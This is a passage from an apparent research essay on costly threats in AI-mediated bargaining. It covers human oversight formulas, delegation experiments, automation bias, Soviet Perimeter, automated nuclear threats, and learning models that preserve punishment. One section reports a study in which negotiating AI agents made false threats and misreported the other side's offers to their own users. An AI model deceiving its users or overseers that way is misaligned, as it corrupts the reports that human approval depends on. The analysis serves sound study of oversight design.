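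D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort one another in several versions of the game, but succeeded only in those where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the others, neither side gave way and cooperation broke down, leaving both worse off.

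## What human oversight does to the decision to carry out a threat

In the experiments on ultimatum games and extortion, the person who felt wronged also decided whether to punish. When an AI system does the bargaining, that person may write its standing instructions before any dispute begins, approve each of its acts, hold a veto, or supply the approval and examples it learns from. Clifton is concerned that the human readiness to punish at a loss will influence the AI's conduct in one of these ways. But a person could also stop a punishment that the AI has recommended.

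### A formula for shared control

Suppose a target has refused a demand, and an AI system advises a person on what to do next. Let *r* be the probability that the AI recommends carrying out the threat, and *a* the probability that the person approves such a recommendation. Let *i* be the probability that the person orders execution unprompted, after the AI has recommended backing down. The execution rate, meaning the share of refused threats that end in execution, is then

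*ra* + (1 − *r*)*i*.

The term *ra* covers punishments the AI proposes and the person lets through, while (1 − *r*)*i* covers punishments the person adds. Two examples with invented numbers show how much the results of the same arrangement can vary.

| Illustration | *r* | *a* | *i* | Proposed and approved | Added by the person | Execution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm AI under an angry person | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.285 | about 0.33 |
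| Punitive AI under a restrained person | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Without oversight, the calm AI would carry out one in 20 refused threats. Under the angry person, the rate rises to about one in three, entirely because the person orders threats carried out against the AI's advice. The punitive AI would carry out half of refused threats on its own, but the restrained person reduces that to one in five, which is lower than the rate for the calm AI and the angry person.

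Human oversight raises the rate at which threats are carried out when the person adds more punishments than they block. Suppose the AI chooses to punish in a share *r* of cases. The person approves a share *a* of those choices, and orders punishment in a share *i* of the cases where the AI chose not to punish. Oversight then raises the rate when (1 − *r*)*i* is greater than *r*(1 − *a*). If the AI rarely chooses to punish, the person has few punishments to block and many chances to add one. With *r* at 0.05 and *a* at 0.8, an *i* of just over 0.01 is enough to raise the rate. With a more punitive AI (*r* = 0.5) and a more restrained person (*a* = 0.4), *i* would have to exceed 0.6.

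Rearranging the formula as *i* + *r*(*a* − *i*) shows how much the AI's advice matters. If *a* and *i* are equal, the person punishes equally often whatever the AI recommends. If the person approves every punishment the AI recommends and never punishes otherwise, the execution rate is *r*. A person who can only veto has an *i* of zero, so the rate cannot exceed *r*.

### Instructions written before the dispute

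A person who writes standing instructions sets the execution rate, *r*, directly, provided the AI follows them faithfully and nobody intervenes later. One would naturally expect such instructions to be less vindictive than decisions made in the moment, because nobody has insulted the writer yet.

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, found the opposite. They recruited 198 Americans online to act as responders in an ultimatum game and in an impunity game, in which rejecting an offer costs the responder that offer but leaves the proposer's share untouched. The offer was always 2 or 3 out of 20 lottery tickets for a $30 prize. Some people saw the offer and then decided. Others programmed an agent to play for them, by marking "accept" or "reject" against every offer it might receive. People who played directly accepted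 62% of the unfair offers, and those who programmed an agent accepted 39%.

These figures average the two games, but only a rejection in the ultimatum game harms the proposer. A responder who rejects an offer in the impunity game gives up their own share in protest, without carrying out a threat. People accepted 32% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 69% in the impunity game, so they rejected far more often when doing so harmed the proposer.

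A further experiment with 300 people separated the effect of using a machine from the effect of deciding in advance. People who played directly accepted 60% of the offers. Those who programmed an agent accepted 45%, and those who stated their answers in advance without an agent accepted 46%. The extra rejections seem to come from deciding in advance, not from using a machine. De Melo and colleagues suggest that someone who has to choose a response to every possible offer looks for a consistent rule, and the norm of fairness provides one. Someone looking at an actual offer of three tickets may think more about the tickets than about fairness.

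The effect also appeared in a negotiation experiment, in which 96 people tried to sell a consignment of phones to a scripted buyer, either directly or through an agent they had trained on example offers. The buyer never offered more than about a fifth of the points available to the seller, and sellers who failed to reach a deal earned nothing. Of those who negotiated directly, 44% reached a deal, compared with 23% of those who used an agent. The agents' final demands averaged 484 points out of a possible 760, compared with 307 for people negotiating directly.

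The wider evidence on programmed agents is mixed. De Melo and colleagues cite Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon, who found that people's programs came closer to game-theoretic play than the people themselves did, and Azaria, Richardson and Rosenfeld, who found that programmed agents took slightly more revenge in a game about trust. All four of de Melo and colleagues' own experiments used small stakes, and people punish less when punishing costs them more.

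In these experiments, the other side couldn't see the instructions, so a harsh instruction couldn't deter it. A company or government could make its instructions a binding commitment by publishing them and making them hard to change. A harsh instruction might then prevent some refusals, but it would also commit the company or government to punishing those that still occurred.

### Approving an act and holding a veto

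Requiring approval differs from allowing a veto in what happens when the overseer does nothing. Suppose an AI recommends carrying out its threat after half of all refusals, and its overseer has time to examine only half of these recommendations and lets through 40% of those examined. If each recommendation needs approval, the unexamined ones lapse, and the AI carries out its threat after 10% of refusals (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4). If the overseer only has a veto, the unexamined ones go ahead, and the rate is 35% (0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4)), which is 3.5 times as high with the same overseer, opinions and workload.

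Either arrangement works only if the overseer exercises independent judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own assessment. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes flight-simulator experiments in which people used a very good but imperfect automated system. They tended to miss problems the system didn't flag, and to follow it even when their training suggested that the aircraft was in danger.

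Their military example is the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft at the start of the Iraq War in 2003. The crews made the final decision on whether to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". In a unit like that, *a* is close to 1, and the execution rate is close to *r* even though a human approves every shot.

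The Patriot crews made a factual error about what was flying towards them. An overseer deciding whether to carry out a threat may know all the facts and still have to judge whether the punishment is worth the losses it would bring. Automation bias is therefore a more direct worry when the AI reports that the target has done what the threat was meant to prevent than when it recommends a response.

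Deference to the AI can also help. If the angry person in the first illustration always followed the calm AI's advice, the execution rate would fall from 0.33 to 0.05. But people don't always defer. Horowitz and colleagues also cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people trusted human forecasters over an algorithm even after seeing it perform better, and lost confidence faster after a machine's mistake than after a person's. An overseer who distrusts the AI in this way can override peaceful advice as easily as aggressive advice.

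In the best-known case of a person resisting a machine, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on watch in September 1983 when an early-warning system reported, at its highest confidence level, that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and told his superiors, correctly, that the system had malfunctioned. Because he doubted that an attack had happened, the episode doesn't show what he would have done after a real one, when retaliation would have been costly and could no longer have prevented anything.

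An overseer might also block a punishment because they feel that machines shouldn't punish people. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) looked for such a norm in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*. In one of their experiments, 1,505 American adults rated how socially appropriate it was to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game, and could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer. Some rated rejections by a person, and others rated rejections by a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Niszczota and Antoniou had predicted that people would find rejection by the model less appropriate, but they found no significant difference overall. In one analysis, the model's rejections scored about 0.1 lower, on a scale from −1 to 1, when the offer was 0 or 2 out of 10, but this difference was no longer significant after they corrected for the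 number of comparisons.

People who share this view would have no special reason to veto a punishment because a machine proposed it. But the experiment measured what people believe others find proper, and the respondents lost nothing when an offer was rejected. An overseer whose own money is at stake might approve punishments less often.

### How the person's presence changes the AI

In the formula, *r* is a property of the AI, but it can change when a person is involved. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11,200 negotiations between AI agents, using eight language models and seven bargaining games. In one condition, an agent received a written description of what its user wanted and bargained alone. In another, the agent could consult the user, who had to consent before any deal became final. A language model played the user and couldn't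 see the agents' messages to each other.

With a user present, an agent's side earned 13.7% more on average, and agents generally opened with more aggressive offers. The share of agents that misbehaved towards the other side roughly doubled. Some threatened to turn to other buyers, although the game had none. Agents also misbehaved towards their own users in 14.3% of games, for example by telling the user that the other side had offered $52 when it had offered $48.

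Pan and colleagues then replaced the user with one who sent only neutral stock messages such as "I'll leave it to you". The gain in earnings disappeared, but the agents still misbehaved, so they were not simply obeying a demanding user. Their misbehaviour was also not correlated with how well they did.

These agents made false threats, but the experiment didn't test whether they would carry out a real one at a loss. It does show two ways an approval step can fail. Adding a person may make the AI more aggressive, which would give that person more proposals to review. The person may also have to judge those proposals from a false account of what the other side did. An overseer who is falsely told that the target insulted them may approve a punishment they would otherwise have stopped.

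### Anger, delay and audience costs

When the AI is calm, the share of threats carried out depends mostly on how often the person orders punishment unprompted. If the person gives those orders out of anger, a pause before the decision should make them less frequent.

In *Let Me Sleep on It* (2011), Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel made responders in an ultimatum game wait about ten minutes between seeing an offer and answering it. Responders accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they answered at once, and between 60% and 80% after the delay. Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Roider and Patrick Schmitz found a less consistent effect in *Cooling Off in Negotiations* (2015), an internet experiment with a 24-hour delay. Rejections fell when people were bargaining over lottery tickets for large prizes, but not over ordinary sums of cash.

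If a delay halved both *a* and *i* for the angry person overseeing the calm AI, the execution rate would also halve, from about 0.33 to 0.16. An approval step can create such a delay, but not if a rule lets the person respond instantly or the conflict moves too fast for reflection.

The results on delay seem to conflict with those of de Melo and colleagues. Answering ten minutes after an offer and programming an agent beforehand both separate the decision from the immediate reaction to the offer, yet the delay made people more accepting and the programming made them less so. People may reject offers for more than one reason, which could explain the difference. *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* describes two possible reasons, negative emotion and deliberate thought about consequences such as upholding fairness or protecting one's reputation. A delay gives the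 emotion time to fade while the responder still has a definite sum to gain, whereas writing rules in advance brings the principle of fairness to mind before there is any sum to give up. If this is right, a pause will do little to stop someone who punishes on principle.

An overseer may also be quicker to punish when the other side uses AI. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* tested five games, including the ultimatum game, and in all of them people made more choices that lowered payoffs when playing against an AI than against a human. However, de Melo and colleagues found that responders accepted unfair offers about equally often from people (50%) and from agents representing people (52%).

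Political leaders can have a reason other than anger to carry out a threat. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down suffers politically at home, and this damage is known as audience costs. Suppose carrying out the threat would lose the country 2, as in the threat game, and the leader feels that loss in full. If backing down would cause the leader a political loss equivalent to 3, the leader does better by carrying out the threat, like the threatener who had deposited 3 with a third party. Unlike in the deposit case, the country bears the loss of 2 while the leader keeps their reputation.

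*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reviews the evidence on audience costs for nuclear threats. In survey experiments by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, the American public punished leaders for failing to carry out an explicit nuclear threat, but not an ambiguous one. Scott Sagan had argued that the prospect of such punishment could trap leaders into carrying out even vague threats.

An AI adviser that counted only the country's losses would recommend backing down, and a leader facing large audience costs would overrule it. That leader would have a high *i* without being angry. A day's delay wouldn't help, because the public would still remember the threat. If the AI's designers instead told it to protect the leader's standing, the same pressure would raise *r*.

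### Teaching an AI by example and approval

People who supply an AI's training data influence *r* in every later dispute, though they may not be present when the AI faces a refusal. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, found that people punish more when they believe an AI is learning from them. In their first experiment, 213 people responded to proposed splits of $10. About half learned that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and saw a reminder in every round. This group rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the others.

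Those people might have rejected unfair offers so that the AI would later make them better ones. A second experiment therefore included a group whose AI would face only other people. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to face the AI themselves, and both groups rejected more than people who knew nothing of any training. Training the AI to be fair cost little, at most 15 cents for each unfair offer rejected. Treiman, Ho and Kool also suggest that people may have hoped others would train a fair AI for them in return.

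Treiman and colleagues didn't tell people how the AI would use their choices. If people meant to discipline an AI that makes offers, but a developer used their choices to train one that responds to offers, that AI would learn from exaggerated punishment and punish more readily than the same people do when no AI is learning from them.

How strongly an AI picks up the habit also depends on how it learns. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people would reject an offer, and that each of the 100 approves only of the choice they would make. An AI that imitates people in proportion to what they do will reject the offer 60% of the time, but one that picks whichever response wins the most approval will reject it every time. Training on approval can therefore turn a modest majority for or against punishment into a fixed rule.

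An AI might instead try to infer what people want from what they do, but its conclusions would depend on what its designers assume about human error. If it watches someone reject an offer of 2 out of 32 and assumes the choice reflects their considered preferences, it must conclude that they care about something besides money. Under the inequity-aversion model, it would infer at least a little envy. It could then apply that preference elsewhere, for example by carrying out a threat against a richer target. If it assumes instead that the person lost their temper and made a mistake, it may conclude that they wanted the money and accept the next low offer on their behalf.

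People who review an AI's past behaviour may approve of punishment that leaves the punisher worse off, even if they had no part in the dispute. In Henrich and colleagues' experiment, two thirds of uninvolved third parties were willing to pay to punish someone who had kept all the money. Reviewers might still be more restrained than the person in the dispute, because they usually haven't suffered the insult themselves.

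Training can also weaken a later approval step. If an AI has learned to punish the kinds of behaviour its overseers resent, it will tend to recommend punishment when they are already inclined to agree. The value of *a* for those recommendations will then be higher than the overseers' general readiness to punish would suggest.

### Taking the person out of the decision

If nobody can approve, veto or order the punishment, the execution rate equals *r*. Leaders can no longer add punishments out of anger or block them out of restraint. The people who built the system and switched it on still chose the rule it follows.

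The Soviet Union came close to such an arrangement with Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". According to accounts that Horowitz and colleagues collected from former Soviet officers, the leadership would switch the system on in a crisis. Light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If the system detected one, it would check for communications with the military's General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set period of 15 minutes to an hour, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker. They could then fire rockets that would transmit launch codes to missile silos as they flew over the country. Some former officials say the system never went into operation, and the accounts differ on how automatic it was.

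In the version these accounts describe, Perimeter removed political leaders from the final decision but still needed approval from the officers in the bunker. In the formula, the machine's rule determined *r* and the duty officers determined *a*. If they approved, the retaliation would be an extreme case of costly execution, because the attack it was meant to deter would already have happened.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the United States, which would make little sense if its purpose were to deter an attack. Horowitz and colleagues report that, according to former Soviet officers, the system was meant to influence the Soviet leaders themselves. A leader who receives an uncertain warning of attack may feel pressure to launch before losing the chance. On this account, automating the last step of retaliation helped restrain the leaders by making it safer to wait, since they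 knew retaliation would follow even if they died.

A threatener may also want the other side to know that a machine is in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated nuclear threat can be more believable than one a leader controls, because a computer doesn't factor in the damage from retaliation unless somebody programs it to. They tested this with three survey experiments in the United Kingdom.

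In each, respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin warned NATO, in deliberately vague terms, not to launch missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or send strike aircraft against them. Respondents then read a version in which Putin explicitly threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did either. In the human-controlled version, Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the automated version, an AI system would launch the weapon when Russia's sensors detected either action, and British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was switched on.

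In the first experiment, in September 2023, respondents read a sentence saying whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second, in February 2024, left that sentence out, which made the two versions more alike and any difference in their effects harder to detect. The third, in October 2024, used the same wording as the second, but the respondents were members of Parliament, and each saw both versions. The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one.

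| | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower | Lower, not significant | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

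In the first experiment, 20% of citizens strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the human-controlled one. Making the threat explicit also had a large effect, whoever controlled the weapon. The share of citizens who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after an explicit threat, and support for defying Russia fell from 54% to 45%. Explicit threats also made citizens more willing to raise defence spending, which could later hurt the country that made the threat. Automation didn't significantly increase that willingness.

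The MPs thought nuclear use about equally likely under human control (38.5%) and automation (39.1%), yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimate when a machine was in charge, because nobody can reason with it in a crisis, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, the MPs may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters because an automated threat was unprecedented.

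These experiments measure what the targets of a threat believe and would support. Nobody in them had to decide whether to launch a weapon after a refusal, so they don't measure what operators do. The 12-point rise among citizens is in how likely they thought the threat was to be carried out, which doesn't show that a human operator would carry out threats 12 points less often than a machine.

Respondents also read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the automated system was active, which gave the threatener an advantage that might be hard to obtain in reality. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation is software, and its effects are difficult to demonstrate before a crisis. They compare a state in this position to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window for the other driver to see. Such a state has given up its freedom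 to back down without gaining the deterrent effect.

### Do people restrain machines or add to the punishment?

The main argument for human control as a restraint is that machines get facts wrong. Petrov recognised a false alarm, and the Patriot crews might have saved two aircraft by doing the same. Horowitz and colleagues note that systems built on fixed rules often perform poorly in situations their designers didn't foresee, whereas people can draw on context. A person who asks whether the target really defied the threat can stop it from being carried out when nobody wants that.

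The argument that costly punishment comes from people applies to disputes in which everyone has the facts right. A responder who rejects an offer in an ultimatum game knows exactly what the proposer offered. In *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, the model recommended rejecting at most 10% of offers, whereas people reject about 40%. GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so its advice is only an example of a low *r*, but if a person overruled that advice often enough to reject offers at the usual human rate, most of the punishment would come from the person.

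The same overseer can block some punishments and add others. Someone may be good at catching a false report of an attack but bad at letting a real insult pass. When carrying out a threat would lose more than it gains, whether oversight helps depends on how often the AI recommends punishment. If it rarely does, the overseer can do little good by blocking punishments and a lot of harm by adding them. If it often does, a restrained overseer is valuable, unless the AI learned the habit from people who share the overseer's grievances.

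None of these experiments measured *r*, *a* and *i* together for the same people, AI and dispute. The evidence on standing instructions and training suggests that people can make an AI more punitive than they are when they play for themselves. The evidence on delay suggests that some of them would relent if they had to confirm the punishment later. Limiting an overseer to a veto would let them cancel a punishment but not order one unprompted, unless they could get around the limit by rewriting the AI's instructions after it refuses to punish.

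## How learning by play can preserve costly threats

Clifton's second kind of AI system learns to bargain by playing against other learners, without a person to obey or copy. This training can preserve threats that would lower the agent's reward if carried out. Training makes poorly rewarded behaviour rarer only if the agent actually engages in it, and an agent whose threats work seldom has to carry them out.

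### Why the pressure to back down fades

In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a small version of the ultimatum game. The proposer makes either a fair offer or a low one. The responder always accepts a fair offer, and both players get 2. If the responder accepts a low offer, the proposer gets 3 and the responder gets 1. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In the subgame-perfect outcome, the proposer makes a low offer and the responder accepts it.

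Replicator dynamics can be applied to a large population of proposers and another of responders, who meet at random and each follow a fixed plan. A plan's share of its population grows or shrinks at a proportional rate equal to the plan's payoff minus the population's average payoff. The rule comes from biology, but Gale and colleagues also derive it from a simple kind of learning, in which agents disappointed by their payoff copy a randomly chosen member of their own population.

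Let *x* be the share of proposers who make low offers and *y* the share of responders who would reject them. A fair offer earns the proposer 2, while a low one earns 3(1 − *y*) on average. A responder who rejects low offers does worse than one who accepts them by 1, but only when a low offer comes along, which happens with probability *x*. This gives

rate of change of *x* = *x*(1 − *x*)(1 − 3*y*)

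rate of change of *y* = −*xy*(1 − *y*).

Low offers become rarer as long as more than a third of responders reject them. The threshold is the same in the original threat game, where the target should give in if the probability that the threat is carried out is above a third, because in both games the demand is a third of the harm. The share of responders who reject low offers never rises, but it falls more slowly as those offers disappear.

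Suppose that at the start half of the proposers make low offers and 80% of responders reject them. At first, *x* falls at a rate of 0.35 and *y* at only 0.08. By the time low offers are down to 1%, about 70% of responders are still rejecters, and *y* is falling at a rate of 0.002. The population settles with every proposer making fair offers and about 70% of responders ready to reject a low one.

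If 60% of responders are rejecters at the start instead, the population ends at the subgame-perfect outcome. Low offers at first become rarer, falling to about 23%, but by then only a third of responders still reject them. Low offers then become profitable again and spread, so the remaining rejecters lose out more often.

Both results can be checked by hand, because the quantity

*y*(1 − *y*)² / (1 − *x*)

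stays constant along any path. In the first case it starts at 0.8 × 0.04 / 0.5 = 0.064. When *x* reaches zero, *y*(1 − *y*)² must also equal 0.064, which gives a *y* of about 0.70. In the second case the constant is 0.192, but *y*(1 − *y*)² is never more than 4/27, or about 0.148, so *x* can't reach zero. For a population that starts with half of its proposers making low offers, the dividing line is exactly two thirds rejecters. It is about 46% if a tenth of proposers start with low offers, and about 87% if nine tenths do.

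No individual responder gains by being a rejecter, because the rejecters lead proposers to make fair offers to everyone, including responders who would accept anything. Once proposers stop making low offers, rejecters don't lose anything either. Nobody then carries out a threat, but the execution rate would be 70% if somebody made a low offer.

### Noise and exploration

This result would matter little if it depended on low offers dying out completely. Even a few would keep penalising rejecters and might eventually eliminate them. Gale and colleagues therefore add noise by having some agents adopt a plan suited to another game, so that they in effect choose at random. Noisy proposers keep making some low offers, and noisy responders can replace the rejecters who are lost.

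Let *m* be the noise rate among proposers and *n* the rate among responders, both small, and let noisy agents choose each plan half the time. When low offers are rare, noise adds them at a rate of about *m*/2 and learning removes them at *x*(3*y* − 1), so *x* settles near *m* / (2(3*y* − 1)). Noise adds rejecters at *n*(½ − *y*), and learning removes them at *xy*(1 − *y*). The two balance when

*n* / *m* = *y*(1 − *y*) / ((3*y* − 1)(1 − 2*y*)).

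For *y* between one third and one half, the right-hand side is never below 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. The threat therefore survives in the small game only if responders are at least about six times as noisy as proposers. If they are ten times as noisy, about 47% of them remain rejecters. With proposer noise at 1%, about 1.2% of offers are low. Responders reject nearly half of those, so they keep carrying out the threat at a loss indefinitely, in roughly one game in 175.

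Gale and colleagues give a reason to expect responders to be noisier than proposers. An agent with limited attention will give less of it to games where its choice matters little. A proposer who misjudges the responders can lose the whole deal, but a responder who wrongly rejects a low offer loses only a small sum.

They also simulated a fuller version of the game, in which proposers could offer any whole number from 1 to the full 40, and responders could set any of these as their minimum. Every plan was equally common at the start. The table shows where offers settled when the noise among proposers was 0.01.

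| Noise among responders | Usual offer out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 1 |

Equal noise is enough to keep offers well above the minimum in the full game, but not in the small one. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* warns against reading such simplified games naively and relates them to the full game. Gale and colleagues also caution against attaching much importance to the figure of 9 out of 40, because it changes with the kind of noise.

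Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, object that the model's high minimum demands come mostly from the noise, because an agent that picks any minimum from 1 to 40 with equal probability will, on average, demand much more than an experienced responder does. They rebuilt the model, along with a similar one by Rand and colleagues, so that agents made only small changes to their existing plans. In the rebuilt Rand model, offers and minimum demands stayed lower unless payoffs had very little influence on which plans spread. Akdeniz and van Veelen also argue that both models fit human behaviour poorly. The models predict that accepting anything is the most common plan and that minimum demands become steadily rarer as they get higher, but experiments don't find this pattern.

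Their objection is weaker for AI systems that explore by choosing among all available actions with equal probability, as the Q-learners described below do, because this design builds in the kind of noise that Gale and colleagues assumed. But if targets explore a lot and threateners explore little, the targets will keep testing the threat, which will help to remove it.

The size of the demand also matters. If an accepted low offer gave the proposer 5 instead of 3, more than 60% of responders would have to be rejecters to make fair offers worthwhile. Noise that divides responders evenly can't keep the share that high, and Gale and colleagues find that the population then ends at the subgame-perfect outcome. The threat's survival also depends on learners responding to the size of a payoff difference. If every responder switched to the better plan as soon as it was even slightly better, a single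 low offer would eliminate the rejecters.

### Why responders learn slowly

In *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, Roth and Erev (1995) found similar persistence in pairs of individual learners. Each learner scores every plan and chooses a plan with probability proportional to its score. After each round, the learner adds its payoff to the score of the plan it used.

Suppose a responder has two plans, "accept anything" and "insist on at least 4 out of 10", each with a score of 5. If it accepts an offer of 1, the score for accepting anything rises to 6, and the chance of using that plan next time rises from 50% to 55%. If it instead insists on at least 4 and is offered 5, the score for insisting rises to 10, and the chance of using that plan rises to 67%. Fair offers therefore reinforce insisting, even though accepting anything would have earned just as much. Rejecting an offer of 1 adds nothing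 to either score. A proposer, by contrast, soon learns to tell a demand that regularly earns 5 from one that regularly earns nothing.

Roth and Erev ran 100 simulations in which a proposer could demand from 1 to 9 out of 10 and a responder set the largest demand it would accept. The subgame-perfect demand is 9. After 100,000 rounds, 9 was the most common demand in only five runs of a version that dropped plans once they became very rare, and in four to six runs of versions where learners kept experimenting with plans close to their favourites.

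An untested threat can survive or fade by chance. In one simulation, the pair settled on a demand of 7 after 2,090 rounds. The responder still alternated between accepting demands up to 7 and accepting any demand, but both plans earned 3, so it had no reason to prefer either. From then on, only chance moved the scores, and by round 100,000 the probability that the responder would reject a higher demand had drifted down to 11%.

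Learning also slowed because each new payoff mattered less as the scores grew. In another version, Roth and Erev reduced every score by 0.1% per round, which stopped this build-up. After 100,000 rounds, the most common demand was 8 in 80 of the 100 runs and 9 in another 12. They extended five runs to a million rounds, and the demand reached 9 in all five.

The length of training therefore matters. Gale and colleagues also expect play to reach the subgame-perfect outcome eventually, but think this would take too long to matter in laboratory experiments with people. A simple computer program can easily play a million rounds, far more than human subjects could.

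Roth and Erev's learners did abandon costly threats quickly in the best-shot game, in which two players contribute to a shared good in turn and only the larger contribution counts. In the subgame-perfect outcome, the first player contributes nothing and earns $3.70, and the second pays for the good and earns $0.42. The second player could threaten to contribute nothing too, but in most simulations the first player learned within 300 rounds to choose a contribution of zero more than 90% of the time.

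Gale and colleagues explain the difference with a two-choice version of the best-shot game. The first player would give in only if about 89% of second players were ready to carry out the threat, whereas in the small ultimatum game a third of responders would be enough. The threshold is higher because the best-shot threat demands almost as much from its target as the target would lose if punished. Learning by play is more likely to preserve threats that demand little compared with the harm, because even a small group of punishers makes giving in worthwhile.

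### When a rejection is an investment

More recent studies use Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. The learner keeps a table with a value Q(*s*, *a*) for taking each action *a* in each situation *s*. It usually takes the action with the highest value, sometimes tries one at random, and then updates the value:

new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation).

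The learning rate α controls how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount factor γ sets how much weight future rewards get, and when it is zero, only the present round's reward counts.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, applied this method to an ultimatum game over a sum of 1. Proposers could offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and responders chose their minimum acceptable offer from the same three values. Two learners played each other throughout, taking turns as proposer and responder, and each knew the offer and the minimum from the previous round. The learners chose a random action 1% of the time.

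After 100 million rounds, learners with a small α and a large γ, such as 0.1 and 0.9, mostly offered 0.5 and insisted on 0.5. Those with a small γ mostly offered 0.3 and accepted it, even if their α was also small. When the low offer was 0.1 instead of 0.3, nearly all learners ended up with the fair split, but when it was 0.45, about half did.

A short calculation shows why foresight has this effect. Suppose a responder stays in its role and receives 0.3 in every round. With a γ of 0.9, this is worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3. If it rejects one offer and the proposer then offers 0.5 in every later round, it gets nothing now, but the later payments are worth 0.9 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.5. Rejecting is still worthwhile if the proposer takes four rounds to give in. With a γ of 0.1, accepting is worth 0.33, while rejecting is worth only 0.06 even if the proposer gives in after one rejection. When one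 rejection is enough, rejecting is worthwhile if γ is above 0.6. In the simulations, fair and unfair outcomes were about equally common when γ was 0.6 and α was 0.12.

These rejections are therefore an investment in later reward rather than threats carried out at a net loss. The responders also choose their minimum before seeing the offer, as under the strategy method. Zheng and colleagues conclude that maximising accumulated reward is enough to produce fair behaviour. This is reasonable for repeated bargaining, but it doesn't explain why anyone rejects an offer from a stranger they won't meet again.

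*Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that these rejections sacrifice payoff now for better offers later. When both players could see the previous minimum, about 85% of their choices were fair. When the proposer could see only its own previous offer, learners whose only objective was payoff no longer reached the fair outcome at all. The responder had gained from setting a high minimum because the proposer could see it and adjust its offers.

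Zhang and colleagues also gave learners a bonus when both players received equal amounts, even if both received nothing. A responder could therefore earn the bonus by rejecting an unequal offer. Let *w* be the weight on the bonus and 1 − *w* the weight on money. With a bonus of 0.2, accepting an offer of 0.3 scores 0.3(1 − *w*) and rejecting it scores 0.2*w*, so rejection scores more in that round if *w* is above 0.6. In the simulations, responders mostly set a low minimum when *w* was 0.5 and mostly insisted on 0.5 when *w* was 0.8.

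At the higher weight, rejecting an offer of 0.3 can mean carrying out a threat at a material loss, even in a single encounter, because the bonus doesn't count towards the material payoff. The designers intended to reward equal sharing, but their formula also rewarded destroying an unequal share.

Foresight and memory matter in other games too. Q-learners cooperate most in the prisoner's dilemma when they have both, according to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026).

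### Spite and strict machines

Punishment can also spread because selection rewards something other than an agent's own payoff. In a small population where agents compete for rank, for example, an agent can gain by lowering a rival's payoff. Suppose that when a threat is carried out, the threatener loses 2 points and one rival loses 30, as in the original threat game. With *N* agents in total, the average payoff of the others falls by 30 / (*N* − 1). If *N* is below 16, that is more than the 2 points the threatener loses, so it gains relative to their average. A developer who trains a handful of agents and keeps the highest-ranked could therefore favour agents that carry out such threats without intending to.

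Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, study another way costly threats can survive. In their simulated one-shot ultimatum game, every individual plays both roles. The spiteful ones offer little and reject low offers. Some individuals are also prejudiced, meaning they treat other prejudiced individuals better than the rest. A spiteful and prejudiced individual might normally offer 0.1 and demand 0.5, but it raises its offer and lowers its demand by *e* when it meets another prejudiced individual.

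When *e* reaches 0.2, two such individuals can reach a deal with each other, because 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.5 − 0.2. At that point, the share of spiteful individuals jumps from very small to about half in a large population under strong selection. Patra and colleagues report that hostility towards outsiders alone didn't produce the jump. What spiteful individuals gain from deals with each other makes up for what they lose by rejecting outsiders' low offers.

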